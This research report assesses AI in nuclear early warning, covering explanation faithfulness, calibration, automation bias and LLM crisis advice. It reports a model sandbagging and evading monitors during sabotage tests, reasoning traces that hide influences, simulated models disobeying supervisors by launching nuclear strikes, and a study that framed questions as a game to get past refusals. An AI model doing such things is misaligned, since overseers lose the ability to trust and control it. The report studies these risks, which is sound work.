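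The sum is right, but an officer could take a brightness score of 45 to mean that brightness alone would have produced a missile score of 55%, when the true figure is 30%. Most of the effect came from the combination. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites a more general result that, without fairly specific assumptions, a large positive score doesn't establish that a feature was important.

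An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed. To test this, researchers often remove the features with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, recounts earlier experiments in which some saliency methods did not respond to changes in the model's parameters. In others, researchers removed the top-ranked features, retrained the model, and found that several methods were close to random. Later work complicated these findings by showing that the way researchers blank out part of an image can distort the test. Attackers can also alter an image's saliency map with changes to the image that people can't see, so a plausible map doesn't rule out deception.

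*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 116 features inside a language model by changing each feature's strength and measuring the effect. SHAP's importance scores correlated only weakly with the measured effects (0.26 to 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match). The scores also did not reliably show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. An officer given such scores for a missile warning would know that the plume's brightness mattered, but could not reliably tell whether it counted for or against a missile.

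There is no settled definition of a "faithful" explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that two published criteria can lead to opposite choices of explanation for the same output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that matching the model's output isn't enough, because a model may process an altered image through different internal steps than it used for the original. A developer who advertises an explanation method as faithful should therefore have to say which test it passed.

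None of these experiments used missile warning data. Attribution still seems useful to developers, who have weeks to investigate and can discover, for example, that a classifier recognises launchers by the concrete they are parked on. A duty officer has only three minutes, and attribution seems a poor use of that time.

### Reading a language model's reasoning

Large language models can explain their outputs in ordinary language, which seems more helpful than a coloured map. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can affect the answer, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. But the model also performs a vast calculation to produce each word, and nothing guarantees that the text describes that calculation.

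*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways in which a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification. Writing may give it room for further computation that the words don't describe. Or the model may hide information in its choice or order of words. The paper recommends a separate test for each, since no single test detects all three.

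Planting a hint in a question can show whether a model's stated reasoning leaves out what influenced its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models that anyone can download, with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. The models did so between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Earlier research had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes, but in only 28.6% of their final answers. A military command that buys an LLM and receives only the final answers would therefore miss most of these acknowledgements.

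These rates depend heavily on how the cases are scored. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, and they counted 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% as faithful. One model ranked first under one method and seventh under another. The methods differed most on hints that gave a person's opinion, such as a professor's preferred answer. The most lenient method counted 97.3% of those cases as faithful, while a stricter one, which required the opinion to appear in the reasoning as a reason for the answer, counted 53.9%. For an LLM that drafts intelligence assessments, the equivalent would be a report that has shifted towards a general's known opinion and mentions that opinion, but not as a reason for its conclusions.

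Another test deletes one sentence of the reasoning at a time to see if the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this with 16 leading models and found that for most general-purpose ones, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 54% on mathematics problems. When the figure is low, an officer who finds an error in one step learns little about whether the conclusion is wrong. A low figure doesn't prove that the reasoning was false, though, since the model may have stated the same point twice or the question may have been easy for it.

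The most favourable evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then altered one or two details and had other models, standing in for people, predict the new answer. Seeing the original model's explanation of its first answer removed 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors. On this measure, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% would remove 30% of errors. However, about 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, in that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 refused to swerve a car into four women to save four men, on the principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

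It may be getting harder to learn from a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it underperformed on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. The company found no evidence of hidden messages in the text.

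According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI also reported that Astra can do many more tasks without any written reasoning. If a model doesn't need the text to reach an answer, the text is weaker evidence of how it got there. This matters for explaining a warning as well as for monitoring a model for misconduct, though the two are different. Google DeepMind has called its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its reasoning remains legible.

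Media reports attribute part of the change in Astra to a looped design, which lets a model compute more internally before it writes anything. OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps.

Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Anyone assessing an LLM for nuclear-related work should therefore ask for the raw reasoning rather than a summary, relevant details of the model's design, and results from all three kinds of test. They should repeat the tests after every update, since the new version's reasoning may be harder to read than that of the version the command approved.

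### What "99% certain" means

A confidence figure is easier to check than an explanation, as long as somebody eventually learns what really happened. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the alerts marked 70%, about 70% should prove correct, and the same should hold at every other level:

P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c

Testers group past alerts by their stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. The share that were right depends on the mix of events. Suppose a classifier labels 99% of missiles and 1% of harmless events as "missile, 99% certain". If the developer tests it on equal numbers of each, about 99% of those alerts would be right. If there were 99 harmless events for every missile, only about half would be right.

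| Setting | Missiles | Harmless events | Alerts marked 99% | Share that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's test | 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 + 10 = 1,000 | 99% |
| One year in service | 100 | 99,900 | 99 + 999 = 1,098 | 9% |

The developer's claim was true in the test, and the classifier still treats each type of event the same way. But harmless events are now 999 times as common as missiles, so only 9% of alerts marked 99% are right. Engineers who know the real mix of events can correct the display, but they must update the correction whenever the mix changes, as it does when a war starts or a country begins a series of missile tests.

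Training can also make a model overconfident. Many training algorithms keep rewarding higher confidence scores for correct answers even after the model gets every training example right, which pushes the scores towards 0% and 100%. Distribution shift makes the overconfidence worse, because the scores often stay high on unfamiliar events.

In this example, people could check the figures because "missile" includes test flights and conventional attacks, which do occur. Nobody can check "nuclear attack, 99% certain" this way, because a tester would have to collect many alerts with that label and count how many were real attacks, and there have been none.

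Past false alarms allow a limited check on a system's claimed accuracy. If a system has raised ten alarms a year for 40 years and none was an attack, a claim that its alarms are right 99% of the time is false. Those 400 false alarms rule out, with 95% confidence, that more than about 0.75% of its alarms are real. But they can't distinguish a true rate of one in 200 from one in a million. And if most of them came in quiet years, they provide very little evidence about an alarm in a crisis, when the rate matters most.

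A warning system should give confidence figures only for questions with known outcomes, such as whether an object is a missile, what type it is and where it will land. Developers can calibrate these figures against test flights, although a mass attack might differ from the tests. Deciding whether a missile launch is an attack depends on political judgement, and attaching a percentage would make that judgement look like a measurement.

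### Whether reliability can replace explanation

Explanations perform so poorly in tests that one can reasonably ask whether anyone needs them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before scientists worked out how it relieves pain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used examples like this to argue that when doctors use AI, accuracy in careful trials should matter more than explanation. By the same reasoning, a military command should choose an opaque classifier that misses one missile in 1,000 over a readable one that misses one in 100. People can't always explain their judgments either. Petrov gave sound reasons for doubting the Soviet alarm in 1983, but he also mentioned a gut feeling, which nobody could have traced to its source.

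The argument works well for tasks with many known outcomes. If technicians have checked all 5,000 faults that maintenance software predicted, the software's record is better evidence of its reliability than any explanation of its predictions.

Nuclear warning classifiers have no track record of detecting real nuclear attacks. Unlike drugs, which are tested in the patients they are meant to treat, these classifiers are tested on substitutes for an attack. Testers cannot make up for this by trying every possible input, which *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) says cannot be done for AI models generally. It also argues that a lack of explanation makes failures harder to diagnose. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that people may have little reason to trust an opaque military system because they will always find it partly unpredictable.

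An explanation can reveal a bad reason behind a correct answer. Suppose a classifier scores 99% on test flights, but attribution shows that it relies on the location of the launch site. Engineers then know, before any attack, that it may fail when a missile comes from somewhere new. Researchers can also test in advance whether an explanation is faithful to the classifier, by altering inputs and measuring the response. This is the best argument for explanation in nuclear warning, but it has the same weakness as the argument for reliability, because an explanation method that was faithful on test flights may not be faithful in a real attack.

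Saltini reports that some specialists consider opaque models unsuitable for safety-critical nuclear work, while others think that better analysis and prediction could justify using them despite substantial risks. They disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. Proven reliability should be enough to justify using an opaque model for maintenance, and perhaps for identifying missile types. But nobody can prove that a model can reliably judge whether an attack is under way, and explanations of its output are too weak to make up for that, so the decision has to rest on evidence that people can check without the model.

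### Simpler models, abstention and the underlying data

A simpler model removes much of the designers' problem, because engineers can read a short list of rules or a formula with five terms, find the rule or term that failed and change it. Simpler models are less accurate, however, particularly on images and in situations that the programmers did not foresee. A compromise is to let a deep learning model measure things that officers can verify, such as the direction of a plume and how long it burns, and let a published rule turn those measurements into an alert. The measuring stage is still opaque, but an officer can compare its results with the heat images. The system also has to be simple enough for the person using it. A crew with three minutes cannot follow a program with 400 rules, even if each rule is readable and an engineer could work through them in an afternoon.

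Abstention means the model declines to answer when it is unsure. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors in 100,000 events. If it abstains on the 2,000 events it is least sure of, and these include 80 of the errors, it makes 20 errors on the other 98,000. Its error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,900, but people have to assess the 2,000 events themselves, which is five or six a day if the 100,000 events span a year. A developer can make almost any model look accurate by letting it abstain more often, so an assessor should always ask for the abstention rate along with the error rate.

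Abstention does not prevent the 20 remaining errors, because the model was confident in those cases. Its reliability depends on the model's calibration, which nobody can verify for attacks. A mass launch could also trigger many abstentions at once. An abstention, like an event flagged for possible tampering, must never count as "no threat".

Of the ways to check an output, access to the underlying data depends least on the quality of the model. In 1979, direct links to the sensors helped officers judge the alarm false in about six minutes, without needing to know why NORAD's display was wrong. SIPRI similarly suggests training and backup arrangements that let operators check information against several sources and systems before accepting an AI recommendation. For an LLM's summary, the equivalent is a link from each claim to the original report, so an analyst can see whether the report supports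 the claim.

Access to the raw data has limits too. Nobody can examine 100,000 events a year, so officers will mostly see data for events the software has already picked out, and access won't help them find a launch it missed. Some data, such as radar images, is also hard for people to read. Crews who rarely work with the raw signal may lose the skill, so a command that relies on this safeguard has to keep training them to read the data without the software's label.

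## Measuring whether operators catch the machine's mistakes

Raw sensor data can expose a false alarm only if the crew looks at it and is willing to believe it over the software. Rules that keep people in control don't guarantee this, and Petrov's success in 1983 doesn't show how often other officers would catch an error. An assessor needs to measure how often crews accept wrong warnings and how often they reject right ones, separately from the software's own error rates.

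### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the machine didn't alert them. For example, a warning crew might miss a real launch in satellite images because the classifier raised no alarm. In an error of commission, people follow wrong advice, as when a classifier flags a nonexistent missile and the crew reports it with high confidence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgment.

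*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the US Army's Patriot air defence system as an example of an error of commission. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot misclassified two friendly aircraft as threats and shot them down, killing three people. In some of the Patriot friendly-fire incidents that year, the system was in a semi-automatic mode that required an operator to approve the shot, and the operator did.

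The operators had reasons to trust the system. Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said the training consisted of rote drills. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience with Patriot, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", according to Breaking Defense (2017).

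### What happened on the USS Vincennes

The usual military example of algorithm aversion is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing 290 people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* gives the common account, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew reported it as military.

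The official inquiry supports only part of this account. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis tracked the airliner accurately and its data showed the aircraft climbing. But Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew had to do that themselves, and the inquiry describes how they went wrong in about seven minutes:

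1. The airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time.
2. An operator checked the aircraft's identification signal and received a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had left his equipment set to the area around the airport while the airliner flew on, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14.
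3. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else disputed the F-14 label.
4. When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, another operator began to report that it was descending. It was still climbing.
5. The captain's air warfare adviser passed this on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He testified that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable.
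6. The captain fired, less than four minutes after he first learned of a possible threat.

Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft. An operator labelled it an F-14 after accepting a machine reading without checking which aircraft had sent it, which is closer to automation bias than to rejecting a machine's advice. There is also a case for calling the incident aversion, because the crew acted against accurate data and the inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone.

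Navy medical staff who advised the inquiry offered a third explanation, "scenario fulfillment". Once the operator who reported the descent was convinced he was watching an F-14, he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. If so, a crew can misread accurate data whether or not they trust the machine. Assessors should therefore test whether crews read their displays correctly under stress, and not only ask how much they trust the software.

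### Testing nine thousand people on aircraft recognition

Accident reports show how crews fail but not how often, because they leave out the times crews caught the error. Experiments can measure that rate. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults.

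Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm", described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

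People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so most often when the adviser was a well-tested human, but when the adviser was still in testing, they followed the AI more than the human. The results also varied with people's background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the lowest scores would change their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. This fits the theory that a little knowledge of AI leads people to trust it before they can recognise its limits.

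But a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, little better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing can reasonably take advice. The study is therefore better evidence of who follows AI advice than of who catches its errors.

### The West Point experiment

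*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measures errors using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves.

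| Result | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

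The fourth row is the most useful for an assessor because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. The cadets were misled less than half as often as the public, but the estimate for cadets is imprecise (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%).

The paper's summary tables give the rates shown here for how often people changed their answers, 14% and 23%, but its text gives 6.5% and 11.6% without explaining the difference. The higher pair is the better measure of the overall rate because it agrees with the nine-country study. The paper breaks down only the lower pair by type of advice, so that pair is still useful for comparing types. In that breakdown, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or AI made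 almost no difference to how often they changed their answers.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' greater willingness to accept advice labelled as well tested as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was sensible given what the cadets had been told, but this advice was no more accurate than the rest, because the researchers had randomised its accuracy. A certificate on a nuclear warning system could likewise make crews more willing to accept its output, even in conditions that the certifiers never tested.

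The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less reliable. The totals of 516 and 1,592 are about what we would expect if they include every easy round with AI advice. If the advice was correct in half of those rounds, both groups "rejected" it about 90% of the time, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of AI from confidence in one's first answer. Their finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias is therefore doubtful.

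The comparison between cadets and the public has other weaknesses:

- The cadets were volunteers. Of the 529 invited, 44.6% completed the survey, in return for a small course credit.
- Cadets are not experienced warning officers, and nobody would die if they got an answer wrong.
- The public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people, and the cadets took it three years later.
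- The cadets were much better at the task in practice. The statistical adjustment should account for some of this, but motivation and selection could also have helped them.
- The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to correct a silent system.

The error rates from West Point don't apply directly to a missile warning centre. In the experiment, the AI was wrong about half the time, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. A warning crew might use its software for years before the software makes a serious mistake.

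### Why better software can lead to more accepted false alarms

People may check a system less carefully if it is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This may be because checking takes effort, and people stop doing it carefully after hundreds of checks have found no errors. But the review compared consistent with varying accuracy, so it doesn't prove that every improvement in accuracy makes people less careful.

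An invented example shows how this could cancel the benefit of better software. Suppose an old warning system raises ten false alarms a year. Its crew has learned to be suspicious and accepts only 2% of them, meaning that they report medium or high confidence in an attack. A new AI system raises one false alarm a year, but the crew now accepts 30%. The number of accepted false alarms is the number raised multiplied by the share accepted:

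- Old system: 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years.
- New system: 1 × 0.30 = 0.3 a year, or one about every three years and four months.

The new software produces a tenth as many false alarms, but officers will alert the President to a false attack more often than before. The command benefits only if officers accept fewer than 20% of the new software's false alarms as real.

| Share of the new system's false alarms that the crew accepts | Accepted false alarms a year | Compared with the old system |
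| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.02 | A tenth as many |
| 10% | 0.10 | Half as many |
| 20% | 0.20 | The same |
| 30% | 0.30 | Half as many again |

A second team or sensor helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the report that the airliner was descending, but it wasn't clear that they had reached that conclusion independently.

A command could also get its crew to accept fewer false alarms by making them sceptical of every warning, but they would then reject some real warnings too. If the software detects 99% of attacks and the crew rejects 10% of correct warnings, the crew will report only 89% of attacks. Any test of the crew therefore has to include realistic simulated attacks as well as false alarms.

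Frequent false warnings can make people careless too. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical treatment machine that often stopped with obscure error messages, so operators got used to pressing a key to continue. When the machine really malfunctioned, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave the patient repeated overdoses. Simply adding alarms to the new system would therefore be a poor way to keep a crew alert.

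### Comparing the remedies

The evidence for remedies is weaker than the evidence for the problem. Better interface design probably has the best support, because accident investigations have identified specific faults. The captain of the Vincennes and his senior officers got much of their information from large screens that could not show altitude in real time. Crowe recommended studying how those screens could show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending and separate crucial information from the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. These changes addressed real faults, but the announcement isn't evidence that later crews made fewer errors.

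Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review of automation bias, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to question an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For a warning crew, a good design might show the satellite and radar readings side by side and ask the officer to enter how many objects each sensor detected before confirming an alarm. Entering the counts would take more thought than pressing a "confirm" button, though an officer could still copy the numbers without considering what they mean.

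More prominent alerts are a less convincing solution. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles to add alerts and checks meant to keep drivers attentive while its software steered. A few months later, the US road safety regulator opened a new investigation into the steering system and the changes, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* says it is not yet clear how well the changes worked.

Some experimental evidence suggests that training helps, since cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did. But West Point differs from civilian life in many ways, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove its training was responsible. The type of training matters too. Rote drills seem to have made Patriot crews trust the system more. The nine-country results also suggest that a short introduction to AI could make people more willing to follow its advice, although the study compared different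 people rather than following anyone through a course. Training should probably include practice in finding the software's errors, with feedback, and not just lessons on how AI works. Commanders also have to check their own orders, because training in scepticism won't help much if the procedures require crews to trust the machine.

Another remedy is for officers to form a judgement before they see the software's answer. This gives them a reason to look at the raw data and makes any disagreement visible. The West Point study doesn't test whether this helps, because every participant judged first. Cadets still followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, so judging first isn't a complete solution. It may also make officers stubborn. The early F-14 label on the Vincennes seems to have influenced how the crew interpreted everything that followed. It would be safer for officers to record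 what they observe, such as the number of heat sources and their direction, and wait to decide what it means. This takes time, and the first warning teams have only about three minutes.

Planted test alarms could measure how well operators perform as well as keep them alert. In airport security, software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of bags and records whether the screener notices them. A nuclear command could plant three kinds of test: a false alarm contradicted by the raw data, a simulated attack that the software detects correctly, and a simulated attack that it misses. The third would measure errors of omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure.

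Planted alarms would give an assessor far more data than real ones. At one false alarm a year, an assessor would need decades to estimate what share a crew accepts. In a simulator, 14 correct rejections in a row would show with 95% confidence that the crew accepts fewer than 20% of false alarms, the break-even point in the example. Showing that it accepts fewer than 2% would take about 150 in a row. These figures assume that the trials are independent and that crews behave as they would on duty. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, which would make the results more realistic.

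Planting test alarms in the live warning system would be dangerous because they could be mistaken for a real attack, as a test scenario was in 1979. Crews might also learn to assume that any unusual alarm is a test and dismiss a real attack. The tests should therefore run on separate consoles that can't send messages to other command posts. Crews will know they are in a simulator and may pay more attention than usual, so their measured error rate will probably be lower than the rate on duty.

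## How language models behave as crisis advisers

Planted alarms work as a test because the tester knows which ones are false. Advice in a nuclear crisis is harder to test because nobody has a set of correct answers to compare it with. An LLM also presents its advice as a fluent argument, which is harder to check than an alarm.

An LLM adviser could summarise reports, assess what an adversary intends and propose options. If mobile launchers left their garrison during a border clash, for example, the LLM might condense forty reports into a page, estimate whether the movement was an exercise or preparation for a strike, and list responses ranging from a phone call to an attack. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, says that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that such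 models already advise human strategists. Axios also reports that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude during the January 2026 raid on the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro. The raid was a conventional operation, but the same kind of software could summarise reports in a nuclear crisis.

### Invented facts

LLMs predict likely words, so an LLM summarising reports may add a detail that fits the reports but appears in none of them. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that testing makes the problem worse, because most tests award a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know".

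Language models can produce false information that looks real. In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing nonexistent court decisions that ChatGPT had generated, complete with names and dates. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the answer was yes. Asking a model to confirm its own output is therefore a poor way to check it.

When an LLM summarizes intelligence, it may invent only a connection between reports. Suppose one report states that launchers left their garrison at dawn, and another that the adversary's general staff met the night before. The LLM writes that the launchers dispersed on orders from the general staff. Neither report mentions an order, but the invented order makes an exercise look like preparation for war. A summary can also mislead by dropping the word "possibly", or by leaving out the one report that announced the exercise.

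Small error rates add up over a long briefing. If each statement has an independent 1% chance of being false, a briefing with 100 statements has a 63% chance of containing at least one false statement. At 0.1% per statement, the chance is still about 10%. Links to the original reports help analysts find invented statements but not omissions, because a missing fact has no link. To find omissions, an analyst has to list the important facts from the reports before reading the briefing.

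### Asking the same question again

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable this kind of advice is. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which evaluates AI models. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and 76 of them concern how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. In these, the model has to recommend no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers put each version of each question to eight models five times, shuffling the options every time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

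Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation. The models recommended nuclear threats far more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. But the same model often changed its advice when the researchers repeated the question. Models gave the same advice all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. This share ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in at least one run and a non-nuclear option in another.

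If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a leader who asks once has a 20% chance of receiving that advice. If five offices ask separately, the chance that at least one receives it, along with a well-written argument in its favour, rises to 67%. An official who already wants to make the threat can keep asking until the model recommends it.

Some of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1, which allows a fair amount of variation. A lower setting would make the answers more repeatable but could hide that the model was close to giving different advice. Consistency also isn't a sign of caution. Gemini was the most consistent on escalation but recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

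### Changing the wording

The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this isn't necessarily bias, since states have different nuclear doctrines. In a smaller sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy. But a leader who asks a model what North Korea will do next might get an answer based on the model's general expectations about North Korea rather than on current reports. The researchers didn't test the models on such predictions.

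They also added two sentences to some scenarios, one saying that the country's survival was at stake and one mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The added sentences increased the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The effect on the other five models was not statistically significant. A worried staff officer could easily write similar sentences without meaning to influence the answer.

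*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports much larger effects from changing the language. Nine models advised the only nuclear-armed side in a fictional contest. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When its side was already winning, the figures were 40% and 0%. Telling the model to do all its reasoning in English, which few officials would expect to affect a recommendation about nuclear weapons, raised the English rate in the second situation from 40% to 93%.

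Touchent's launch rates are not estimates of what the models would advise in a real crisis, because the prompt told the models that their leaders expected to win, the opponent could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. Touchent also presented the decision as a move in a board game, because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about nuclear use. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language used.

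Sensitivity to wording can be useful. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) shows two simple ways users can change how escalatory a model's output is, and argues that this should temper claims that LLMs are inherently dangerous. That is fair, but users can also steer the advice towards force. The paper's stated aim is to match recommendations to users' needs, but a leader who is about to make a mistake needs disagreement, which a model steered by that leader may not provide.

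### Early crisis simulations

Testing a model with single questions doesn't show how each side responds to the other. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had LLMs run invented nations and choose among actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in these simulations every model escalated at first, peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and most models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. According to Jensen and colleagues, the escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. A 2025 test of 12 later models had similar results, and some models disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

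Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a US–China wargame to both LLMs and national security experts. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes the LLMs as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues, as quoted by Touchent, say more cautiously that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether people would have been more reluctant than the LLMs to use nuclear weapons.

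### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models went through the same steps:

1. Assess the situation and the opponent's credibility.
2. Predict the opponent's next action.
3. Announce an intended action, called the signal.
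4. Choose the real action, which could differ from the signal.

Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000 but didn't show the numbers to the models. To include accidents, he gave the simulation a 5% to 15% chance of replacing any action at the nuclear levels with one up to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident.

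The table counts a game between two copies of the same model twice, once for each side, so each model has 14 games. The last two rows exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear signalling or higher (125+) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" or higher (450+) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or higher (850+) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
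| Full-scale nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% (chosen) | 14% (both accidents) |
| Action matched signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from symbolic gestures of restraint to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action the models took was returning their forces to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of all actions.

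GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. The median of the highest level it reached in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. On Payne's ladder, that is a rise of six or seven steps, from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to somewhere between threatening the enemy's cities and preparing to strike them.

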